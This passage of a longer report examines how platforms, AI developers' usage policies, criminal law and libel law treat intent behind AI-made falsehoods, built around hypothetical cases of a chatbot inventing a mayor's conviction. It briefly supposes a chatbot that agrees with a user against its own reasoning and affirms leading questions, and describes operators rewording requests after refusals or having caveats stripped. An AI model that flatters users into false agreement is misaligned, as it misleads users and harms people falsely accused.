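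That left a voluntary industry code as the only Australian instrument on the subject. Its administrator, the industry group DIGI, opened a review in 2025. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025), the review's primary question was whether to remove misinformation from the code and keep only disinformation. Academics at UTS opposed this, arguing that platforms have a responsibility to act on misinformation too. The change would make intent much more important, since a platform would have to judge a poster's motives before the code applied, and a chatbot's hallucinations would presumably fall outside the code.

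### What platforms test for

The big social platforms mostly check whether a post is false and harmful, whether the people behind it are deceiving others about who they are, and whether AI-made images, video or sound need a label.

TikTok has been the most explicit about ignoring intent when it judges falsehoods. Its 2025 guidelines, quoted in MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation*, prohibit misinformation that could cause significant harm "no matter the intent of the person posting it". TikTok's advertiser policy, *Misinformation*, also applies "regardless of intent". TikTok announced that new guidelines would replace the 2025 guidelines from 24 September 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026).

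A practical reason for such a rule is that it is easier to automate. *Statement of reason details*, a European Commission entry in the EU's public database of platforms' moderation decisions, gives TikTok's wording about intent as the ground for a decision. It records that TikTok used automation both to detect the violation and to make the decision. TikTok (2025) says automation identifies and takes down over 85% of removed content, counting all types of violation. An automated system can compare a video with claims that fact-checkers have already rejected, but it would do much worse at working out what the poster believed.

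Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has no general ban on falsehoods. Meta's *Misinformation* explains that such a ban would be unenforceable because the truth changes, people know different things and Meta's own access to the facts is imperfect. Meta removes false claims when they are likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes. These include wrong voting dates, falsehoods about whether a candidate is running, and some false claims about vaccines. Under the rules for preventing violence, a claim counts as misinformation once "an authoritative third party" determines that it is false, whether or not the poster believes it.

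YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* mixes purpose and effect in a single sentence. YouTube prohibits content "aiming to mislead voters" about when, where or how to vote, and false claims that "could materially discourage voting". One of the examples is simply telling viewers an incorrect voting date, so a moderator could probably remove an honest mistake about the date, despite the word "aiming".

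X has the narrowest rules of the four on plain falsehood. Its *Authenticity* policy (2025) covers fake accounts, spam, scams and misleading media, but has no general rule against writing something untrue. X's general rules separately cover posts that may mislead people about how to take part in an election. *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy* (Sifaoui, 2025) describes a rewrite of this rule that extended its formal definition to censuses, major referendums and ballot initiatives.

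The emphasis on media dates back to at least 2023. When California required platforms to list their policies on "Disinformation or misinformation", X's *California Terms of Service Report Q4 2023* named two, one of them about synthetic and manipulated media. X later merged that policy into its authenticity policy, according to its *California Terms of Service Report H2 2024*. The merged policy mentions an "intent to deceive people" about where a picture or recording came from, but only as an alternative to sharing it "in a deceptive manner". X may do nothing if it cannot reliably tell whether media is misleading.

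#### Deception about who is posting

Rules on fake accounts depend partly on intent. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* defines inauthentic behaviour as deception by a network of accounts or pages under common control, with the goal of misleading Meta or its users or of evading enforcement. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is an especially sophisticated form, in which false identities are central and the operators take steps to avoid detection. Meta applies these rules "agnostic of content or ideology", so it could remove a network that posted only accurate news if one person ran the accounts while posing as forty local residents.

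Platforms can enforce this kind of intent test because the evidence is largely on their own servers. Login records, account creation dates and the timing of posts may indicate that the forty residents are one person. Nobody sets up forty false identities by accident, so doing so is strong evidence of an intent to deceive. The same records would reveal very little about whether that person believed the mayor was guilty.

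Other platforms have similar rules. X prohibits using fake personas "for the purpose of deceiving others" and running several accounts to inflate a post's popularity. TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023), which TikTok has since replaced, banned covert influence operations and posing as a person who doesn't exist "with a demonstrated intent to mislead others".

Chatbots may weaken some of the evidence of intent. X forbids people to post "substantially similar or identical content" from several accounts, and repeated wording is an obvious way to spot a network. But a model can rewrite the article about the mayor in forty styles. Platforms would then have to rely more on who controls the accounts and less on what they post.

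#### Labels for AI-made media

Meta requires people to disclose when they post photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that was digitally made or altered. It may also label images, video or audio that carry a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. These rules depend on how the content was made and how it might affect people, so Meta can label a fake video even when someone shares it in good faith.

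Neither rule covers text, so an article that a chatbot wrote needs no disclosure and gets no AI label. The ban on false voting dates still applies to it, because Meta's *Community Standards* cover all types of content, "including AI-generated content". X made a similar choice in March 2026. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) reports that X would suspend users from its revenue-sharing programme for posting unlabelled AI-generated war footage, which it would find through notes from other users or traces that AI tools leave in a file. Plain text copied from a chatbot usually carries no such traces.

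### The mayor cases on Facebook

Meta's rules are detailed enough to apply to the six mayor cases. Here we assume that the mayor is standing for re-election and that the article or answer reaches Facebook only if somebody posts it there.

| Case | What reaches Facebook | What Meta can do under these rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model invents the conviction | Nothing, unless the user posts the answer | Nothing about the answer; a post can get a fact-check or a note |
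| 2. Liar orders and posts the article | The article | Fact-check or note; removal if the liar uses a network of fake accounts |
| 3. Believer orders and posts it | The same article | Exactly the same |
| 4. Owner's instruction to disparage | Nothing, since the chat box is on the newspaper's website | Nothing |
| 5. Outsider plants fake court reports | Nothing, unless somebody shares them | Remove any network of fake accounts that promotes them |
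| 6. Answer agrees, against the model's own reasoning | Nothing, unless the user posts the answer | Nothing about the answer; a post can get a fact-check or a note |

Meta would normally leave the bribery claim up no matter who posted it, because the claim isn't likely to lead to imminent violence and doesn't mislead anyone about how to vote or who is running. If the chatbot had written that the mayor had withdrawn from the race, Meta's rule on whether a candidate is running would call for removal whenever a user posted it. The subject of the falsehood therefore matters far more than the poster's intent. TikTok might also have left the bribery claim up, since its 2023 rules excluded reputational harm from the harms that justified removal.

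Meta's misinformation policy does not distinguish between the liar and the believer. If the liar posts under a real name, both articles stay up, perhaps with the same note underneath. But if the believer runs twenty fake accounts to spread what they think is an important truth, Meta can take down the network. The believer's sincerity about the mayor is no defence, because Meta is acting on the deception about the accounts.

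Of everyone in the six cases, the newspaper owner has perhaps the most elaborate way of misleading voters, but fares best because none of it takes place on a social platform.

### Where chatbot answers escape these rules

Platforms wrote their rules for posts, and most chatbot answers aren't posts. When a chatbot invents a criminal conviction, only the person using it sees the answer, so no other user can report it, and there is no poster whose account a moderator could suspend. The Australian bill had a similar gap. It largely exempted private messages between users, and would have counted a message as public only above a default limit of 1,000 recipients. A chatbot can give the same false answer to far more than 1,000 people without any single conversation coming near that limit.

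When a user pastes a chatbot's answer into a post, the platform deals only with the user from then on. It may not know that a model wrote the text. Even if it does, the relevant intent is now the poster's, and someone who innocently repeats a hallucination is in much the same position as someone who repeats a newspaper's mistake. For the related case of software that posts by itself, X's authenticity policy sensibly makes users "ultimately responsible" for the third-party applications they allow to use their accounts. This rule assigns responsibility without requiring a theory of what the application intended. It doesn't cover someone who asks a chatbot for a falsehood and lets others post it, though developers' usage policies may apply to the original request.

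Chatbots also vary their answers, which makes their falsehoods harder to fact-check. Fact-checkers choose claims by reach. Meta's partners concentrate on the most viral posts, and TikTok consults a database of claims that fact-checkers have already examined. These methods work best when many people repeat the same claim. Suppose that 10,000 voters ask a chatbot about the mayor, and it tells a few hundred of them about invented convictions for bribery or fraud, in various years. None of these claims goes viral, and a fact-checker can't see how many people have read each one. If the fact-checker asks the chatbot again, it may name a different crime or answer correctly.

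On X, a chatbot can post in public. Grok, the chatbot of xAI, a company under common ownership with X, replies to users from an account of its own. If Grok wrote there that the mayor had been convicted, it would be hard to find a breach of the authenticity policy. The account doesn't pretend to be a person, and the sentence isn't manipulated media. There is also no separate user to hold responsible, since the account belongs to the chatbot's own developer. (A court in Hamburg has held xAI responsible for a false statement from that account.)

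### Corrections by users and by AI

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and let users add notes to posts instead. The change took effect that April, but partner organisations continued to rate viral posts in many other countries. The two methods differ in who decides that a post is misleading and how much agreement that decision needs, but neither involves determining intent.

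A note appears only if contributors who normally disagree both find it helpful, as Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* explains. X pioneered the method and published its algorithm, which Meta used as a starting point. In its basic form, the algorithm predicts how user *u* will rate note *n* as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the average of all ratings, iᵤ is how generously the user tends to rate notes, and iₙ is how helpful the note is to people of every outlook. The product fᵤ × fₙ measures how closely the user's viewpoint matches the note's. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from past ratings and publishes notes with a high enough iₙ.

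In a simple example, a note reads "The court has no record of a conviction", the average rating is 0.5, all users are equally generous, and f is +1 for the mayor's supporters and −1 for the rival's. If the supporters rate the note 1 and the rival's side rates it 0, the viewpoint term accounts for the whole split (fₙ = 0.5) and iₙ is zero, so the note doesn't appear even though it is true. If both sides rate it 1, fₙ is zero, iₙ is 0.5 and the note has a good chance of appearing. This protects users from partisan notes, but it may leave a false claim uncorrected when one side refuses to give it up. A small town may also have too few contributors for a note to get enough ratings.

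In July 2025 X began a pilot that lets AI programs write notes. Human contributors still rate them, and an AI-written note, like any other, is published only if raters with different viewpoints agree that it is helpful. X therefore doesn't need to know whether the program intended to inform readers. But raters might find a fluent note helpful even if it contains a plausible mistake.

Many people skip the notes and ask a chatbot directly. On X, they often tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. Nobody votes on the verdict before it appears, so its reliability depends on the chatbot. The error rates that Forum AI and Dewey Digital found before the 2026 midterms give some idea of the risk, although both firms tested answers to questions, not verdicts on posts. The risk may be higher for a user who asks "The mayor was convicted in 2019, right?" if the chatbot tends to agree with users.

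A chatbot would also have trouble meeting the IFCN's standards, even if it were usually right. The network's members must publish their method, name their sources, and correct mistakes openly, trying to make sure that people who saw the original see the correction. A developer could partly meet the first two requirements. Corrections are harder, because the developer would have to find and tell everyone who had received the false verdict about the mayor, in whatever wording.

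## The user who writes the prompt

Platforms treat a chatbot's text as the user's own once the user posts it. Many people would also say that the intent behind a falsehood belongs to the user who requests and publishes it, because they see the chatbot as a tool, like a typewriter.

There are good reasons to hold this view. In the mayor cases, the liar knew that the mayor was innocent, chose the accusation and decided to post the article, and the model's part in writing it changes none of that. The model is much like a press secretary who innocently passes on the boss's lie. On this view, we also don't have to decide whether a model can intend anything, and the liar can't use the excuse that the chatbot wrote the article.

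The view also gives a sensible result for the believer, who is responsible for the post but meant to inform people. When the model invents the mayor's conviction, though, the user has only asked what the mayor is known for. If only the user can hold the intent, there is no intent behind that falsehood.

Unlike a typewriter, a chatbot can tell the user things. Suppose a user who believes that someone was convicted of a crime asks for an article saying so, and the chatbot replies that it can find no record of a conviction. If the user insists on the article anyway, they do so after a warning. By the Model Penal Code's standards, that one exchange could turn the user from a believer into a liar, or at least into someone reckless, and the developer would have a record of it.

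### What developers forbid

In their usage policies, developers set out what people may do with their models. Maria Giovanna Sessa, of the nonprofit EU DisinfoLab, compared the policies of 11 leading chatbots, looking for explicit references to misinformation, bans on related activities such as scams and impersonation, methods of moderation and reporting, and penalties.

In late 2026, five large American developers had rules that used different terms. Anthropic and Meta used "disinformation", Google used "misinformation", and OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the new name of Grok's developer xAI, used neither. For users who lie and users who believe the falsehood, it matters more whether a rule depends on the user's purpose.

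| Developer | Rules that depend on purpose | Rules that depend on content or scale | Does the believer break them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fake personas and news outlets "in order to mislead"; intentionally hidden sponsorship | Misleading information about a person; false information about candidates | Yes, read literally |
| OpenAI | Deceit, fraud, impersonation | Defamation; campaign messages at scale | Only if the article counts as defamation |
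| Google | Misleading claims and impersonation "in order to deceive" | Hardly any on falsehood | No |
| Meta (Llama models) | Disinformation and defamation, under the heading "Intentionally deceive or mislead others" | None under that heading | No |
| SpaceXSI | Deceptive impersonation; forging or fabricating information | Defamation; showing a person in a false light | Only if the article counts as defamation |

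The liar probably breaks all five companies' rules. Whether the believer has defamed the mayor depends on the country. An English court could hold the believer liable for an honest mistake, but in the United States the mayor would have to prove that the user knew the charge was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the broadest rules on content. It forbids people to use Anthropic's products to create or spread "deceptive or misleading information" about a person, or to generate false information about candidates, and neither clause mentions what the user believed. Read literally, the second clause even covers an honest user whose question about a candidate produces a hallucination, which Anthropic surely doesn't intend. The first clause is under the heading "Do Not Create or Spread Disinformation", and "disinformation" usually implies intent. In an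 earlier version, the heading said "Misinformation" and the clause also mentioned "the intention of targeting" someone, a phrase Anthropic has since removed.

Purpose matters more in Anthropic's rules on organised campaigns. A group may not invent news outlets to mislead people about where content comes from, or seed the sources AI systems draw on with pages that misrepresent their origin. The policy calls everyone who sends input to an Anthropic model a "user", including businesses that build products on the model, so the newspaper owner with the system prompt must also follow the policy.

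OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) contain no general ban on false content. They forbid deceit, defamation, election interference and political campaigning. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as generating or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. This definition doesn't mention truth or intent, so a volunteer who has ChatGPT write 5,000 truthful, personalised emails supporting the mayor breaks the rule. A liar who orders a single false article is not campaigning under this definition, but the rules on deceit and defamation still apply. OpenAI says it restricts campaigning to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

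An earlier version of Anthropic's policy went further and barred people from using its products to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate". Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which took effect that September, replaced this blanket ban with one on deceptive or disruptive uses, so a user's honesty now matters more. None of the changes OpenAI lists in its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) concerns deception or elections.

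Google most consistently bases its rules on the user's purpose. Four of the five rules on misleading activities in its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) end with the words "in order to deceive". The fifth covers frauds, scams and "other deceptive actions", which are usually deliberate.

Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3 and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* have similar wording. But anyone can download a Llama model and run it on their own computer, where Meta never sees the prompts. Meta's rule therefore depends on intent in a setting where Meta has almost no evidence of it.

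SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) has no clause on elections or influence operations. An influence operation would probably still break its rules against fake accounts, deceptive impersonation and fabricated information.

Developers enforce these policies partly through training. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that many developers use human feedback to make their models less likely to produce prohibited output. Meta's technical report on Llama 2, for example, listed defamation among the risks that this training was meant to reduce. The model may therefore refuse a request before any employee has considered the user's purpose.

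Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes a test with 300 harmful requests about elections, such as attempts to generate misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. The test depends on the two sets of prompts being different. But a user who is lying and a user who believes the falsehood can send the same prompt, and a model would need further evidence to refuse one and help the other.

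### How developers infer a user's purpose

Most of the further evidence comes from the rest of the user's activity. Developers can look at earlier prompts, how the user connects to the service, and what appears online afterwards. They publish some of what they find in threat reports, which describe accounts they have banned. OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and hacking as well as covert influence operations.

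OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) shows how the inference works. The operators of a group of accounts used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community in Israel. A post recommending a think tank's article looks harmless, but the operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. They also used virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia.

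OpenAI then looked beyond its own records and sampled 36 articles from the institute's website. Of these, 34 had been copied from elsewhere, and one, on migration, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. The website also published a "sovereignty index" that cast Russia in a favourable light. It is much harder to think of an innocent explanation for all of this evidence together than for parts of it. An honest Russian admirer of the institute, for example, might use a virtual private network and prefer to write in good English.

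Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations, including one that Anthropic traced to a French digital advertising agency. The agency used Claude to write and rewrite stories for about 70 fake local news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. About 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 fake commenters promoted them. The journalists named as authors didn't exist. On one day in September 2025, several of the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

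The agency prompted Claude to rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. One person could sincerely believe either version but hardly both, so whoever ordered them can't simply have been arguing for their own beliefs. Anthropic concluded that the agency was selling influence to clients, though it couldn't confirm who the clients were.

Some users reveal what they know about a particular claim. In a case that Anthropic links to Russian state media, the model marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. That doesn't prove the user knew the claims were false, but it is good evidence of recklessness. In Malaysia, the operator of an election-manipulation platform asked for help with a dossier that Claude identified as political defamation, then proposed more innocuous wording and kept going. Someone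 who rewords a request after a refusal may just be trying to get past an overcautious filter, but this operator was also running about a thousand fake accounts.

Others tell the chatbot what they are doing. Bloomberg Government's report *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also had it edit status reports on other covert operations. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI says it then found online activity consistent with some of the tactics the user had described. The users described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also asked ChatGPT to polish work reports. The reports showed how they tried to avoid detection.

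Much of this evidence concerns deception about who is speaking, and both companies define influence operations largely in those terms. OpenAI's definition covers deceptive attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is responsible or what they intend. Anthropic's requires an intent "to deceive, distort, or covertly influence", which could include covert use of true stories. A liar who uses one account, writes one prompt and posts under their real name leaves little evidence of this kind. The reports also provide little information about how common such liars are, because Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and novel.

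Developers also see only part of an operation. Anthropic can see people preparing articles with Claude, but it needs outside evidence to learn what happens afterwards. Social platforms see the posts but usually not the prompts. Detecting an operation early may help limit its audience. The French network got little engagement from real readers, and the Burke Institute's posts typically had few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

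A user can appeal if the developer misjudges their purpose. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated detection and human review, followed by notices, possible restrictions for repeated violations, and appeals. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists the severity of a violation and the user's record among the factors the company weighs. A user who sincerely believed a rumour could explain in an appeal where it came from, but the company can't easily check whether the explanation is true.

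### Criminal offences that depend on what the sender knew

Prosecutors need stronger proof than a company needs to close an account. Section 179 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send a message containing information the sender knows to be false, intending to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience, without a reasonable excuse. It doesn't matter who created the content, so pointing out that a chatbot wrote the article is no defence. But the user has to send the article to somebody or publish it, since asking a chatbot to write it isn't enough.

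The believer commits no offence under section 179, because the believer doesn't know the claim is false. That remains true even if the believer is careless and hopes to ruin the mayor.

More surprisingly, the liar may also be innocent of this offence. The offence depends on harm to the audience, and if the liar only wants voters to choose the rival, the article deceives its readers without harming them in the sense the Act requires. The liar does commit the offence if the article is meant to cause the mayor serious distress and the mayor could foreseeably come across it.

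Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, an older election law, fits the liar better. It covers false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, made to affect an election result. Someone who makes such a statement has a defence if they can show that they believed it and had reasonable grounds to do so. A user who believed a rumour would therefore have to explain why the rumour, or a chatbot's article based on it, was reasonable grounds.

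Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA) separates punishment from correction. Section 7 makes it an offence to communicate a false statement of fact in Singapore while "knowing or having reason to believe" that it is false and that it is likely to have one of several effects. These include influencing a parliamentary or presidential election and reducing public confidence in the government. Singapore doesn't elect its mayors, so suppose the article accuses a candidate for parliament instead.

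The liar would then very likely commit the offence, and the prosecution would not need to prove a wish to hurt anyone. The believer's guilt depends on what they had reason to believe. If their only source was a rumour that nobody had contradicted, they may be innocent. If the chatbot had warned that no court record existed, a prosecutor could argue that they ignored good reason to think the claim was false. The UK offence does not cover this middle case, because the prosecution must prove actual knowledge.

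Section 11 lets a minister issue a Correction Direction against either user, requiring them to publish a notice about the falsehood even if they neither knew nor had reason to believe that the statement was false. The minister must consider the correction to be in the public interest, and ignoring the order is an offence. This is a reasonable way to treat the believer, who has done nothing wicked but has left readers with a false belief. It also gives ministers considerable power, because they first decide what is false and anyone who disagrees must challenge that decision afterwards.

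POFMA also has an offence for bots, which it defines as programs made or altered to run automated tasks. Section 8 prohibits making or altering a bot with the intention of using it to communicate a false statement of fact in Singapore, or of enabling somebody else to do so. A liar who builds a program to post the article from many accounts could fall under this section. Typing an ordinary prompt into somebody else's chatbot probably doesn't "alter" it, though writing its system prompt might.

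American legislators have proposed a bill that also depends on what the user knows. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which OpenAI supports in *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, would ban "knowingly distributing" materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. The bill wouldn't help a town's mayor, who isn't a federal candidate.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

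Lawyers are the best-documented users who unknowingly spread a chatbot's falsehoods. They ask for precedents, the model invents some, and the lawyers cite them in court. Judges then have to decide what the lawyers knew and publish their written reasons.

In US federal courts, the starting point is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Unlike the believer who posts about the mayor, a lawyer who signs a court document certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who never opened the cited cases has therefore broken the rule, even if they sincerely trusted the chatbot.

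Bad faith can still decide whether the court may punish the lawyer. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawyers opposed an airline's motion with cases that ChatGPT had invented. The New York judge raised the question of sanctions himself, and federal courts there require proof of bad faith when a judge does so. He found it mainly in what the lawyers did after the filing. When the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases, the court ordered the passenger's lawyers to provide copies. They supplied texts that ChatGPT had also generated and gave the court misleading explanations. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and indicated that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem early.

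In a 2024 decision, the same court found no bad faith in a filing that cited three nonexistent cases. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, had got the cases from Google's chatbot, then called Bard, which he said he had taken for a kind of search engine. He passed them to the lawyer representing him, who filed them without checking. The judge thought the lawyer had been negligent, perhaps grossly so, but imposed no sanctions on either of them.

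The English High Court drew a similar distinction in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), where it considered two sets of fake citations. One solicitor had relied on his client's research and didn't know that the cited cases were invented, so his conduct didn't meet the threshold for contempt of court. The judges rejected the explanation of a barrister in the other matter and held that the threshold was met, but chose not to start contempt proceedings. They referred both lawyers to their professional regulators.

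Some judges now treat extreme carelessness almost like bad faith. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations without finding that they knew the citations were fake. Such a ruling becomes easier to justify as the risk becomes better known, because a lawyer who has read about *Mata* and still doesn't check citations is reckless rather than merely negligent.

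Two appeals courts continued this trend in early 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and rejected ignorance of the risks of generative AI as an excuse. The court suggested that the penalty would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had been more candid. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each after they resisted its questions about how fake citations had got into their briefs. The judges didn't need to establish that a chatbot had produced the citations, because the lawyers had a duty to check them either way.

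A public database of court cases involving invented citations, kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, had passed 1,200 cases worldwide by April 2026, about two thirds of them from the United States. Many involve people who represented themselves. The database includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem, so it can't show how often invented citations go undetected.

Judges in these cases have inferred intent from conduct they could examine, such as whether the lawyer checked the citation, what the lawyer did when someone questioned it, and whether the lawyer told the truth about it. A fact-checker or platform could apply part of this test to the believer, though it can only ask for an explanation, while a court can compel one. For example, if the mayor sends the believer the court's register and the article stays up unchanged, the mistake no longer looks honest.

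### Honest questions and provoked answers

None of this identifies a deceiver when a user asks an honest question and doesn't share the answer. The user who asked what the mayor is known for made no claim about the mayor and published nothing. Unlike a careless lawyer, who vouched for the citations by signing the document, this user hasn't vouched for anything.

Companies can still try to use contracts to make users responsible for a chatbot's answers. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) define "User Content" as what the user types and what the service generates, with a few exceptions, and make the user responsible for all of it. Users must check the output before they use or share it, and they agree to cover the company's losses from claims related to their use, as far as the law allows. SpaceXSI also warns that the service may hallucinate and that incorrect output doesn't represent the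 company's views.

It is fair to hold people responsible for what they choose to share, but these terms make the honest user responsible for the invented conviction as soon as it appears on the screen. The terms assign responsibility, but they don't show what anyone intended. The mayor never agreed to them, so they can't by themselves settle what the company owes the mayor.

A company may also say that the user provoked the falsehood. When the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for defamation, Google accused him of misusing developer tools to produce false statements. This argument is sometimes fair. If someone orders the chatbot to write that the mayor took bribes, and then complains that it did, the falsehood is the user's own. But a user who asks a leading question, such as "Wasn't the mayor convicted in 2019?", may simply want to know, and a chatbot that answers yes appears to confirm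 the rumour.

A user can deliberately provoke a false answer without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose the mayor hears about the false answers and tries 50 differently worded questions to see how easily the chatbot repeats the accusation. The mayor wants the false sentence to appear as evidence of a fault, and doesn't want anybody to believe it. The mayor's prompts might explain why the sentence appeared in those conversations, but not why it appeared for the voter who had asked an ordinary question the week before.

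## The company that develops the model

When a voter asks a chatbot an ordinary question about the mayor and it invents a criminal conviction, the voter's prompt does little to explain the falsehood. The developer chose the training text, decided which answers to reward and released the model, so the mayor may well say that the company lied. But no employee wrote the sentence, and probably none saw it before the voter did. American courts have had to work out what a company in that position knew, because libel claims by politicians and other public figures usually depend on it.

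### Actual malice, and who has to have it

The "actual malice" rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1964. The Times had printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King that misstated several facts, including how many times police had arrested King. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that public officials can win damages for falsehoods about their official conduct only if they prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ill will is neither required for actual malice nor enough to prove it. The Court later extended the rule to public figures, such as celebrities and prominent activists.

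"Reckless" requires more here than in the Model Penal Code, where ignoring a serious risk is enough. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court required evidence that the defendant actually had serious doubts about the truth of the statement. The plaintiff must also prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

*Gertz* allows states to let private persons win by proving negligence, though if the subject is of public concern, they must prove actual malice to recover more than their demonstrated losses. If a chatbot invented a criminal conviction for a plumber, the plumber would normally need to prove only negligence, while an elected mayor would need to prove actual malice.

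*Sullivan* also dealt with when an organisation knows something. The Times had news stories in its own files that contradicted the advertisement, but its advertising staff hadn't checked them. The Court held that the files didn't prove knowledge, because the state of mind had to be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) applies the same rule to a chatbot's developer. The plaintiff must eventually prove that responsible individuals, rather than just the company in general, had actual malice. So even if a developer's training text included the court register showing that the mayor has no record, the company wouldn't know this in the legal sense.

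At a newspaper, the people responsible are usually the reporter and the editors, but at a developer it is much less clear who they are. The researchers who trained the model and the managers who released it can change how it behaves, but they have probably never heard of the mayor. An employee who handles complaints may know that the claim about the mayor is false but have no power over the model. A company could therefore have all the elements of actual malice even though no single employee has both the knowledge and the control. If courts require one person to have both, a developer could reduce its legal risk by keeping its complaints staff away from its engineers, a result the Supreme Court is very unlikely to have intended.

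### Walters v. OpenAI

*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first libel suit against an AI developer over a hallucination. In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun website AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against the attorney general of Washington state. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), by Clay Calvert, a media-law scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, describes the exchange. Riehl first pasted in passages from the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them correctly. When he then gave it a link to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and couldn't read it. Riehl tried the link twice more, and ChatGPT eventually produced a false summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

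The complaint contained nothing of the kind. Riehl, who was on the foundation's board, found the story suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters still sued OpenAI. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, stresses that Cason gave three independent reasons, each enough for OpenAI to win.

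Cason held first that the output wasn't defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken it as fact. Riehl had received replies stating that ChatGPT couldn't open the link and that its information ended in September 2021, before the lawsuit began. OpenAI had also shown him repeated general warnings about errors, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up.

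Walters also failed to prove fault. On negligence, he had no evidence of what precautions a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have taken, or that OpenAI had failed to take them. He argued instead that OpenAI shouldn't have released a system it knew would hallucinate. That rule would impose liability without fault. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Cason's answer that it would make OpenAI pay for every mistake "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors".

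Walters also failed to show actual malice. Cason treated Walters, whose programme had an audience of over a million, as a public figure. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations, and Walters offered no evidence to the contrary. He had shown that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could make mistakes, but Cason required him to show that it was aware "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false. There was no evidence that anybody at OpenAI could have known this about the answer Riehl received.

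Finally, Walters had suffered no damage, as he admitted under questioning. He couldn't get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, according to the ABA Journal.

The ruling is a weaker precedent than its result suggests. It comes from a trial court, in a case where the reader was sceptical, the plaintiff had no losses and nobody contradicted the expert. Goldman, a law professor who thought the suit should never have been brought, also sees a problem with the expert evidence. If a court judges negligence by industry standards, a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the standard it is judged by, while smaller developers may struggle to meet it.

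Better evidence might also have helped Walters on the central point. A summary of a document that the model can't open is almost certain to be wrong. If Walters had found internal tests showing that ChatGPT regularly invented such summaries when users insisted, he could have argued that OpenAI knew this type of output would probably be false, even though nobody there had heard of him.

### What a disclaimer can do

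In *Walters*, OpenAI's warnings helped the company both by affecting what a reader would believe and by providing evidence that it had taken care. These effects are best considered separately, because warnings might have one without the other.

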